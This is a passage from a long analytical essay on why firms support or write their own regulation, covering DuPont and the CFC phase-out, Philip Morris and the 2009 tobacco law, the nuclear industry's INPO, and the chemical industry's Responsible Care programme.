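The best-known explanation for DuPont's support of the phase-out is that the company had a replacement ready and wanted governments to create a market for it. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading substitute for refrigeration, in 1980. DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives shortly before and after the Montreal Protocol. In 1988 the head of its Freon division spoke of "a billion-pound market".

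Maxwell and Briscoe give a more careful account. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, so nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal. Only a few large companies could make the substitutes, so DuPont could expect better margins than on a bulk chemical with many producers. Customers would accept the higher price because the refrigerant was a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator.

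By a rough estimate, DuPont's plan was attractive only if the substitutes earned much wider margins than CFCs had. The company had invested more than $500 million in alternatives by 1993. If it sold half its old volume at five times the old price, sales would rise from $600 million to $1.5 billion. At the old 3 percent margin, profit would rise from $18 million to $45 million. The extra $27 million would be a return of about 5 percent a year on the investment, which is poor for a risky project.

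In 1986 this was a forecast about products not yet on the market. DuPont's research spending shows how little it had committed. Smith and Falkner (2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*) both describe that spending.

| Period | DuPont's public position | Spending on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | Evidence too weak for broad controls | $3–4 million a year (Smith), or about $70 million over five years (Falkner) |
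| Early 1980s | Against further controls | None |
| About 1985–86 | Moving towards a worldwide limit | $5 million |
| 1988 | Complete phase-out | Over $30 million |
| 1989 | Complete phase-out by 2000 | Over $45 million |

The two figures for the 1970s are far apart, but in both cases spending collapsed and then recovered mostly after the treaty. A company that had made a breakthrough would have been building plants before 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe report that European producers suspected DuPont of having made a breakthrough, which made them wary of its change of position.

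The replacements for CFCs were still uncertain in March 1988. DuPont told the Los Angeles Times that safety tests on HFC-134a would take at least five years (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). A promising replacement for the solvent used on circuit boards had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Allied-Signal, the second-largest American producer, was testing its own compounds, and Japanese companies were also competing to develop replacements.

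Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, called the idea that ready substitutes made the treaty easy "simply erroneous" in a reply in Grist (2011). He wrote that chemists had known of a couple of dozen plausible alternatives since the 1970s, but that the threat of regulation drove their development. Roger Pielke Jr. argues in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that technical progress made political action easier. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) supports Parson on the period after the treaty. It compares CFC substitutes with molecules that have similar uses but no connection with ozone, and finds that patents on the substitutes rose after countries signed. This result does not rule out that DuPont's earlier discoveries made it more willing to accept the treaty. DuPont knew which chemical to pursue, but not yet whether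 it was safe or how to make it cheaply.

Some observers have also suggested that DuPont gave up CFCs because its patents were running out. This is very unlikely if Smith's expiry date is right, because DuPont would have already sold CFCs without patent protection for about forty years. Company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence, but they had an incentive to say so. New patents on substitutes could still have helped DuPont keep competitors out of the market for those chemicals.

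### The evidence and the promise

DuPont said it had followed the science. It had promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence turned against them, Heckert repeated the promise on 4 March, and the evidence came out eleven days later. One executive testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. *Making of the Ozone Hole* (Abbotts, 1990) recounts that Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, told the New York Times about his children's delight at the news and said that "it felt good".

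The timing supports this explanation best, because neither the substitutes nor the law changed between 4 and 24 March. McFarland was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, and he and Steed recommended cutting production as soon as the panel's report came out. McFarland had presumably seen the findings before Heckert wrote his letter, so either he had kept them confidential or they had not yet reached the chairman.

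Benedick thinks the report settled the matter, with CFCs "implicated beyond dispute". Falkner denies that it was conclusive or dictated any particular policy, and points out that most industries that used CFCs kept defending the 50 percent cut. Hoechst, Germany's biggest producer, endorsed an eventual phase-out only in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95 percent reduction. All of these companies had access to the same report, so their different responses must have had other causes.

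Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had in effect made its choice in 1986, because capping a growing market would lead customers to look for substitutes. The report then brought forward a decision the company could already afford. They also describe pressures that had little to do with the ozone layer. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs warned that competitors would announce their own exits first and take the credit, and managers expected the findings to bring stricter rules soon anyway. DuPont denied that the senators' letter had affected its decision. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, when its representatives toured the Senate to explain the new policy, they skipped Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

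The belief that CFCs were dangerous therefore probably explains when the phase-out happened, and DuPont's commercial prospects explain why that belief was enough to bring it about. DuPont had responded to the 1974 theory of ozone depletion by campaigning for delay, when it had no profitable alternative to CFCs. Its small financial stake in CFCs also helps explain the change, much as railway shares may have made some British landowners less determined to defend the Corn Laws. But CFCs had never been central to DuPont's strategy, so the small stake cannot explain why the company changed its position in 1986 rather than ten years earlier.

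### American rules and European rivals

Maxwell and Briscoe think the fear of domestic regulation mattered a great deal in 1986. Steed and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. EPA officials were publicly saying that stopping the build-up of chlorine would take an immediate 85 percent cut. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act had let the EPA regulate, without proof of harm, any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and endanger health. That low standard would also have made it hard for the EPA to defend doing nothing if environmental groups sued.

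DuPont had already learned in 1978 what an American ban could cost. A worldwide rule would at least apply to competitors such as Atochem and Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) too. DuPont probably preferred no rule at all, then a slow worldwide limit, then the Montreal cuts, and finally rapid American cuts. It wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten. Once some rule became likely, DuPont campaigned for a slow worldwide limit and settled for the Montreal cuts. Hacker and Pierson call this kind of preference "induced."

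The US government considered acting alone. *Stratospheric Ozone Status* (Bledsoe 1987), an issue summary sent to White House staff, listed domestic controls "in lieu of or in addition to" a treaty, and the option of delaying any action. Some officials were then trying to weaken the American position, arguing among other things that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Benedick says that American industry stayed conspicuously out of this campaign and then endorsed President Reagan's strong position for the final talks. If DuPont had only feared regulation, it would have been tempted to help the officials who wanted delay. It may have judged that Congress and the EPA would act whatever the White House did, but its restraint suggests that by 1987 it had other reasons to want a treaty.

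The treaty's terms could still have favoured the Europeans. In an oral history published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, a US trade negotiator described a dispute in which the Americans wanted to limit each country's production plus imports minus exports, while the Europeans wanted to limit production alone. Suppose Europe makes 100 tons and exports 40, while the United States makes 100 and exports none. A freeze on production would let Europe keep exporting, but American companies could export only by supplying less to customers at home. Under the American formula, exports would not count against the exporting country's limit, so American companies could compete for those foreign buyers. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support depended on assurances that no provision would give European producers an advantage.

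The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* explains DuPont's support for the phase-out as a way to raise rivals' costs. That explanation fits small producers best, especially those in developing countries, which could not afford to develop substitutes. It fits DuPont's main competitors less well. Maxwell and Briscoe count the large European companies as joint winners, and in 1989 observers expected ICI to start making HFC-134a only several months after DuPont. Against ICI and Atochem, DuPont seems mainly to have wanted to end the advantage they had held since 1978. Germany's two producers, Hoechst and Solvay, wanted something similar when they adopted a 1995 deadline and urged their government to seek the same cuts across Europe.

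### What DuPont got

The Montreal Protocol did not protect DuPont from harsher American rules. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits that producers could make as CFCs became scarce. It also limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs do, and set an eventual ban on the most widely used one. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, and had warned that even the possibility of regulating them would discourage investment. President George H. W. Bush later moved the American phase-out of CFCs forward from 2000 to the end of 1995.

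In January 1990 DuPont testified that a July 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. In October 1991 it adopted 1996 as its own target, citing new findings that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). That year its executives also urged the EPA to speed up the official timetable. DuPont had planned to start selling HFC-134a, a CFC substitute, by the end of 1990, so by 1991 it had a commercial reason as well as a scientific one to want CFCs gone.

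Its customers also upset the plan. Electronics manufacturers found that they could clean circuit boards with water or a compound derived from citrus fruit, or change the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of the main CFC solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs. Car makers could not switch as quickly, because 140 million American cars still needed CFCs for their air conditioning. At the government's request, DuPont kept making CFCs for a year longer than it had planned.

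Falkner concludes that the producers never found a "win-win solution", because they had fought regulation for over ten years and then paid heavily to replace a profitable niche product. Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise that the treaty could turn a marginal business into a lucrative one. Falkner is probably right if we compare the treaty with no regulation, although he notes that margins on CFCs were below average. In 1986, however, DuPont expected American rules, and Maxwell and Briscoe's view is more convincing if we compare the treaty with those. All three would agree that DuPont kept considerable influence over the terms. The international agreements did not require producers to license their technology to developing countries, and in 1992 American negotiators won permission to keep using HCFCs in the air conditioners of large buildings until 2030.

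Oye and Maxwell (1994) argue in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* that environmental rules work best when they benefit the companies they regulate. They call such cases "Stiglerian situations" and expect the rules to be stable. As their theory predicts, the companies in the CFC case did not try to undo the rules, but governments kept tightening them.

### The replacements become the problem

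Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the family that includes HFC-134a, contain no chlorine, so they do not attack ozone as CFCs do, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. About twenty years after its reversal on CFCs, DuPont backed an HFC phase-out, according to the MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*. A DuPont manager explained that in refrigerants "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, and the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020 required the United States to phase them down.

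Producers had a commercial reason to support these rules, as they did with CFCs, because a company with a newer and more expensive refrigerant gains when the law phases out the older one. The manager's remark is unusually frank evidence for that motive, though DuPont made less from the end of the CFC cycle than he implied. Smith found that it held CFC prices down during the phase-out to keep customers for its substitutes, and Congress taxed the windfall. DuPont had opposed controls on CFCs for twelve years, but its resistance to controls on HFCs was much shorter. It supported the HFC phase-out years before Kigali, having learned from CFCs that a ban on its own product could create a market for the next one.

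## Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker and the owner of Marlboro, began asking for federal regulation in 2000. Unlike DuPont, which could afford to give up CFCs, it did not intend to stop selling its product. It wanted Congress to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate cigarettes on terms that would keep them legal and palatable.

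### A victory in court and a request for a law

In August 1996 the FDA claimed authority over tobacco, arguing that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. Its rule restricted advertising that children might see and banned sales to anyone under 18. Philip Morris and four competitors sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) explains the Court's reasoning. Drugs and devices must be safe and effective, and cigarettes are neither, so the FDA would have had to ban them. The Court found that Congress had clearly never intended a ban.

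*Thank You for Regulating* (Barker 2009) dates Philip Morris's change of policy to February 2000, so the company changed course before it knew it had won. It denied that this was a reversal, saying it had objected only to rules for medical devices. Its record partly supports this. In 1997 the large cigarette companies accepted limited FDA authority in a proposed settlement with state attorneys general, but Congress did not approve the deal. A harsher bill failed in the Senate in 1998. That year 46 states settled their lawsuits against the companies for $206 billion over 25 years.

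### What the company's papers show

The settlement also opened the companies' files to the public. For *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), McDaniel and Malone searched Philip Morris documents from October 1998, when managers began discussing a new policy on regulation, to December 2004. They found 18,000 documents and judged about 3,000 relevant, most of which dated from 2000 and 2001.

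Philip Morris appears to have supported regulation mainly to repair its reputation. In 1997 and 1998 its own polls found that 45 to 49 percent of Americans viewed it unfavourably, which hurt its share price, political influence and employee morale. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, the senior vice-president for corporate affairs, told the board that regulation was part of a larger plan to make Philip Morris a normal, legitimate company. The plan also included advertisements about its charitable giving, programmes to discourage young people from smoking, and a new name for the parent company, Altria. In a poll that month, the proportion of people with an unfavourable view of the company fell from 50 to 35 percent when they learned that it supported regulation.

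In public, Philip Morris talked more about predictability. It had asked 12 focus groups to judge explanations for its position, and they found business reasons more believable than moral ones. According to an internal memo, the company then chose "stability, predictability and uniformity" as its core message. Predictability may still have been a true motive, since a single set of federal rules was valuable to a company facing lawsuits across the country. But because the company had tested its public explanations for believability, they are weak evidence of its motives.

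Philip Morris also hoped for protection from those lawsuits. Under the "reasonable" regulation it described in a 1998 legal paper, adults would accept the inherent risks of smoking. The government would make sure that manufacturers did not add to those risks and keep smokers informed about them. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) read this as a plan to shift liability from the company to smokers and the government. Cigarette makers had already defended themselves in court by pointing to the warning labels that Congress required in 1965. When the Justice Department sued the industry for racketeering, Philip Morris cited its support for FDA regulation as evidence that it had changed. A federal judge still ruled against the companies in 2006, and an appeals court upheld her ruling in May 2009.

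Parrish also argued to the board that some regulation was inevitable. He expected the Republican Congress of 2001 to write a more reasonable law than a future Democratic one, so he thought it better to act at once. This is accommodation, stated more plainly than in any of the earlier cases. The papers McDaniel and Malone cite contain no plan to take customers from competitors. But executives in 2001 knew that outsiders might read their papers, so they had reason not to write such a plan down.

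### The terms it wanted and the terms it got

Philip Morris's law firm wrote several versions of a model bill, and its lobbyists gave wording to members of Congress. In 2001 the company supported two Republican bills, a narrow one from Representative Tom Davis and a broader one from Senator Bill Frist. It tried to hide this support to avoid appearing to dictate the law. Parrish told the Washington Post that the company had "significant problems" with the Davis bill, while its public relations firm was apparently preparing talking points for Davis.

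The company published most of its terms in a white paper in March 2001, but left out one of the most important, that Congress keep the preemption clause of a 1965 law. The clause barred states from requiring their own warning labels, and courts had interpreted it as also blocking some claims for damages. When Frist's staff drafted a repeal of the clause, the company's chief lobbyist told them the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill.

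Both bills failed. In 2004 Philip Morris endorsed a broader bill from Senators Edward Kennedy and Mike DeWine, which passed the Senate but failed in negotiations with the House. A later version became the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which President Obama signed on 22 June 2009.

| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted around 2001 | The 2009 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banning cigarettes | No power to ban | No power to ban |
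| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | FDA can lower it, but not to zero |
| Taste | No changes that would make cigarettes unappealing | No such limit on the FDA |
| Marketing | Only the limits in the 1998 settlement | The 1996 rule, plus any limits that free-speech law allows |
| Warnings | Text only, on 25 percent of the pack | Large graphic warnings on front and back |
| "Light" and "ultra light" | Continued use | No use without FDA approval |
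| Reduced-risk products | Test of the effect on individual smokers | Test of the effect on the whole population |
| State powers | Keep the 1965 preemption clause | More power over marketing, none over product standards |

Philip Morris won the terms that kept cigarettes legal and addictive, and lost most of the others. *Philip Morris' FDA Gambit* (Givel 2005) found that the 2004 bill was compatible with almost all the core principles the company had set out in 1999. But by 2009, the bill allowed the FDA to order changes that adult smokers would find unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service calls protection against such changes a key requirement for the industry, and some earlier bills had included it.

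McDaniel and Malone suspected that Philip Morris endorsed the 2004 bill knowing it would not pass, and so got credit for supporting a law it would never have to obey. That is less likely given that the company still supported the bill in 2009, when Democrats controlled Congress and the White House and the bill was close to passing. Altria's chief executive did repeat the company's objections to some of the advertising limits, which he thought violated the First Amendment.

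The Act also banned fruit, clove and other flavours from cigarettes within three months, but exempted menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of a market worth about $70 billion. Many observers thought Congress granted the exemption in exchange for Philip Morris's support, according to the Congressional Research Service. But Lorillard, which opposed the bill and made the leading menthol brand, Newport, probably benefited most. The FDA could still ban menthol later if it found that a ban would protect public health.

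Unlike the meat packers, cigarette makers pay for their own regulation, through fees based on their market shares. Philip Morris had about half the market, so it took on about half of the cigarette makers' fees. The fees cost every company roughly the same per pack, so they gave Philip Morris no advantage over its competitors. Any advantage it gained came from the rules on marketing and new products.

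### Why its rivals fought the bill

R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, the next two largest companies, said they supported regulation in principle but opposed this bill. Philip Morris had about 51 percent of the market and Reynolds about 28 percent, according to Investor's Business Daily. In *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a Reynolds spokesman told Convenience Store News that the bill was "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades". Alan Blum, a doctor who campaigned against smoking, suggested renaming it the "Marlboro Protection Act".

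Their main argument was that marketing restrictions protect the market leader. If companies can hardly advertise, smokers tend to stay with the brand they know, and more of them knew Marlboro than any other. The rules on new products also protected the leader. Cigarettes already on the market on 15 February 2007 could stay without review. A later product needed FDA approval unless it was a minor change or "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. The Congressional Research Service found it hard to imagine how a conventional cigarette could pass the full review, so a rival could no longer win customers with a new kind of cigarette.

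The Washington Times (2009) reported that smaller manufacturers also feared the expense of complying. The cost of keeping records or preparing an application does not rise in proportion to sales. If Philip Morris and Reynolds spent the same amount, Reynolds would spend about 1.8 times as much per pack. Congress reduced this burden for the smallest companies by giving them at least four extra years to meet manufacturing standards and more time to test their products.

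All of this fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. Glantz and colleagues thought that even a perfect law would have favoured Philip Morris, because it would tend to preserve the existing market. One of the company's lawyers also told a member of Congress that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", since their opposition would keep the bill from looking pro-tobacco.

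When Reynolds, Lorillard and other companies sued in August 2009 to overturn the Act's marketing and labelling rules, Altria did not join them. This is only weak evidence that Altria supported the law rather than merely accommodating it, because the company had nothing to lose by staying out. It would benefit from any ruling its competitors won and could keep its reputation for cooperation if they lost.

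### The split among health groups

The American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association, the American Lung Association and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids all opposed the Davis bill in 2001. It would have stopped the FDA from making cigarettes unpalatable, and the groups warned that companies could cite any small drop in smoking as proof that the agency had done so. But they endorsed the 2004 bill and its successors, which gave the FDA broader powers.

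Tobacco was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, and the health groups argued that only the FDA had the expertise to regulate it. Cigarette makers did not have to disclose their ingredients or test their products as other manufacturers did. In 2007 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended giving the FDA broad authority over tobacco. By 2009 more than 1,000 health and faith groups supported the bill, according to the Congressional Record (2009). They did not consider Philip Morris an ally. When one of its executives said the company had "partnered" with the leading health groups on the 2004 bill, those groups wrote to demand that it stop using the word.

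Glantz and colleagues thought that the groups had accepted too little, as public health advocates had done before. The 1965 law put warnings on cigarette packs, but for more than forty years it also stopped states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising. In 1970 advocates worked with the industry to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. That also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to run to balance the advertisements, and the messages had been having more effect than the advertisements. Advocates had done better when they refused to compromise, as they did over smoking on aircraft, which Congress banned on short flights in 1988 and eventually on all flights, despite vehement opposition from the tobacco companies.

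Critics also objected to some of the Act's details. The FDA had to consider whether a rule was technically achievable and whether it would create demand for smuggled cigarettes, which gave companies grounds to sue. The industry got three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee for tobacco. Glantz and colleagues thought the groups that negotiated the Act's basic terms should have demanded more after the 2008 election, because they had agreed to those terms when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power.

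Other critics doubted that the law would reduce smoking at all. Michael Siegel, a public health professor at Boston University, told the Senate that nobody could count the lives it would save "because they do not exist". A blog post on Tobacco Analysis (2009) argued that Philip Morris would never have supported a bill that substantially threatened its sales. That argument leaves out accommodation, the motive Parrish had described to the board.

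Andrew von Eschenbach, then the head of the FDA, warned in 2007 that the agency's involvement might make people think cigarettes were safe. Philip Morris had reason to expect this too, because 63 percent of people in its own poll agreed that FDA regulation would lead the public to believe cigarettes could be safe. The 2009 Act tried to prevent this by forbidding manufacturers from suggesting to consumers that the FDA endorsed their products.

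Joel Nitzkin of the American Association of Public Health Physicians called the bill "a big gift to Philip Morris", according to Landman. He complained that it protected the cigarettes already on sale while making it harder to introduce less harmful products. In 2008 seven former US health secretaries asked Congress to ban menthol too, because more than three-quarters of African American smokers used menthol cigarettes.

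Both sides wanted the FDA to regulate tobacco. They disagreed mainly about whether Congress would have passed a stronger law if Philip Morris had opposed it. Bills had failed in 1998, 2001 and 2004, and the Senate never voted on the one the House passed in 2008. But the House passed the 2009 bill by 298 votes to 112, which suggests that its sponsors could have asked for somewhat more. Some members, though, may have voted for it only because Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, supported it.

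### Market shares and FDA action since 2009

Philip Morris held about half of the cigarette market both before the Act and well into the 2010s, and its share had slipped to about 46 percent by 2024. The law may therefore have changed little, even though the company's steady share resembles the frozen market its rivals had predicted. Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015, combining the bill's two main opponents. Cigarette sales fell steadily, and the companies began to compete over vapes and nicotine pouches.

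The FDA has used its strongest powers slowly. It proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022 and sent a final version to the White House budget office in 2023, but the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. Days before President Biden left office that month, the FDA proposed cutting nicotine in cigarettes to a minimally addictive or nonaddictive level. The FDA's *Tobacco Product Standards* lists that limit only as a proposal. Tobacco companies have blocked the graphic warnings in court. A federal appeals court upheld the delay of the latest set of 11 warnings because the FDA had probably exceeded its authority to adjust the existing ones, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*.

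Glantz and colleagues were therefore right to expect years of litigation. The Act's supporters can reply that without it the FDA could not have proposed any of these rules. But a menthol ban and a limit on nicotine, the largest threats to Philip Morris's cigarette business, had not taken effect 17 years after the company accepted the law that made both possible.

The review of new products has caused Altria more trouble. In 2016 the FDA extended its authority to e-cigarettes, so the system that had protected established cigarettes also restricted the products Altria meant to replace them with. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) reported that the agency has a huge backlog of applications and routinely misses its legal deadline for deciding them. Altria's vape and pouch subsidiaries challenged the approval rule in court. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants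 In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reported that R.J. Reynolds, which had fought the Act in 2009, asked to join them. The companies complained that the FDA was delaying their products for years while illegal Chinese ones flooded the market.

The FDA has been yielding to pressure. Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice (2026) reported in May, in *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up*, that the agency had loosened its regulation of new vapes and pouches, which could let hundreds more onto the market. In June the agency proposed a rule to help it identify illegal foreign products. In September it announced a review of its approval system, citing a federal lawsuit in Texas as one reason.

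Altria's chief executive, Sal Mancuso, defended the company's decision to sue in an interview with Rogelberg (2026), *Altria CEO says 'responsibility needs to be at the heart'*, saying he wanted "an even playing field" on which "bad actors" were not better off than responsible companies. Reynolds had made a similar complaint about Philip Morris's bill before 2009. Altria still wants the FDA to keep unapproved products off the market, but it also wants the agency to approve Altria's own products faster.

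## Nuclear operators and chemical makers: rules written by the industry

Unlike Philip Morris, which asked Congress to regulate it, American nuclear utilities and chemical makers wrote their own rules. Both industries did so after an accident at one company turned the public against the rest. The nuclear programme helped to get a plant's managers dismissed within nine years. The chemical programme let its members report on themselves for more than ten years, and members cut pollution no faster than companies that had never joined.

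### Three Mile Island and the nuclear institute

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The public's reaction kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for over thirty years, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which examined in 2011 whether oil companies could copy the utilities' response. A presidential commission on the nuclear accident told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of their own chief executives.

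*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the fullest account of INPO and draws on well over a hundred interviews. Officials told Rees that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards the utilities united against what he calls "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". A utility with an excellent plant could lose the right to run it because of a bad plant in another state.

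INPO inspects every plant about every two years with a team of around 20 people. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one visit. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, spends two weeks on site and then writes a report, which is deliberately not a checklist. INPO pays industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

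Each plant gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every plant's grade. There were 26 of these executives at the time of the oil spill inquiry. About 40 percent of plants get a 1, and 10 to 15 percent get a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all conference guests, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, which a former nuclear executive likened to winning an Academy Award.

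The grades also affect insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns jointly, insures plants against damage and lost output and charges less to those with better INPO grades. It also requires its customers to belong to INPO or prove they have equivalent oversight. No utility has ever left INPO, and one that tried would probably lose its insurance. Membership is legally voluntary, but the threat of exclusion makes INPO's standards binding in practice.

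INPO keeps its grades from the public, but it meets with the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

### Peach Bottom

From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, where they found employees asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the company's response, INPO scheduled more inspections and sent more letters. On 31 March 1987 the NRC, prompted by INPO's concerns, ordered the plant to shut down. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, quotes INPO's president as calling Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

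When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for reopening, INPO convened a panel of industry experts that condemned it as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The oil spill commission, citing Rees, says this was when the industry learned that INPO had "a great deal of clout".

Peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom. INPO complained for more than two years before the NRC closed the plant. But the NRC might not have acted without INPO's reports, and the other utilities then helped remove managers whom a federal agency would have found hard to dismiss.

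Some critics doubted that the regulator was much of a threat. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, complained that since 1984 the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring operators to do anything. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

The industry's record improved. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The absence of another meltdown is also weak evidence of INPO's effect. In 1985 an NRC commissioner cited an estimate of a 50-50 chance of another severe accident within twenty years. By that estimate, the industry had an even chance of avoiding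 one without any improvement.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies already knew that the public tended to lump them together. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) reports that in the early 1980s Dow Canada compared opinions of the company at different distances from its plants, and found that people within six kilometres held specific opinions about Dow. Polls in the United States showed that people living further away did not distinguish between chemical companies. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

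Canadian chemical companies launched a code of conduct called Responsible Care in 1985. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Nash compared such codes and found that trade associations police their members' environmental practices only in industries that the public or the government considers untrustworthy or unsafe.

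The American version had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices. These specified what companies should do, but not the results they had to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" in waste without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so, and antitrust law limited the other penalties it could impose.

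### Whether members cut pollution faster

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the programme using the toxic emissions reports that 3,606 American chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to file with the EPA from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by harmfulness, giving more weight to those for which the law treats a smaller spill as an emergency, so one pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it on how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

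The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the others, as we would expect if they worried about a shared reputation. They also polluted more than similar companies. King and Lenox suggest that such companies had the most to gain from looking responsible.

Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simplest comparisons they improved more slowly. In a stricter test of whether a company's progress changed when it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left, so this test could have missed a real effect. Total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox think the programme may have put more pressure on non-members.

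Another weakness is that companies chose whether to join. If those that found it hardest to cut pollution joined for help, members would look worse even if the programme worked. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tries to solve this by relying on the fact that a company joins as a whole but pollutes plant by plant. For example, if local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow becomes more likely to join Responsible Care, but that pressure does not directly reduce emissions from its plant in Louisiana. If emissions in Louisiana change anyway, membership is the likely cause.

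They applied this method to 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to their size. In several versions of the analysis, their toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher than it would have been outside the programme. The average plant was improving by 6 percent a year, so the difference was equal to more than a year's progress. In the final version, published in 2013 with a larger sample of 3,278 plants, members' pollution was 15.9 percent higher, equal to nearly four years' progress at that sample's annual rate of 4 percent.

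The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found a benefit for the average plant. The method assumes that a company's plants do not share cleaner technology. If Dow's engineers took what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, the estimates would be wrong. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this assumption statistically, but such tests cannot fully rule the problem out. They also found that some companies in King and Lenox's data had misunderstood a question about changes in their output, so a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

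Accidents seem to be different. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, studied accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital, and found that the programme made members safer. This fits the companies' motives, because an explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry, while a plant that releases slightly more solvent than its neighbour attracts little attention. King and Lenox also argue that the industry was protecting its reputation rather than the air and water, so it could benefit by changing opinions without changing its emissions.

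The chemical industry eventually accepted that self-reporting was not enough. Its spokesman told The Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with outside verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates mandatory independent certification for all members to 2005, twenty-one years after Bhopal.

### Why only one of them had force

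| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 26 utilities, which ran every commercial plant | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical firms |
| Competition among members | Limited by government regulation | Strong |
| Who checked | Visiting inspectors | The company itself |
| Who saw the results | Every chief executive, and the insurer | The trade association |
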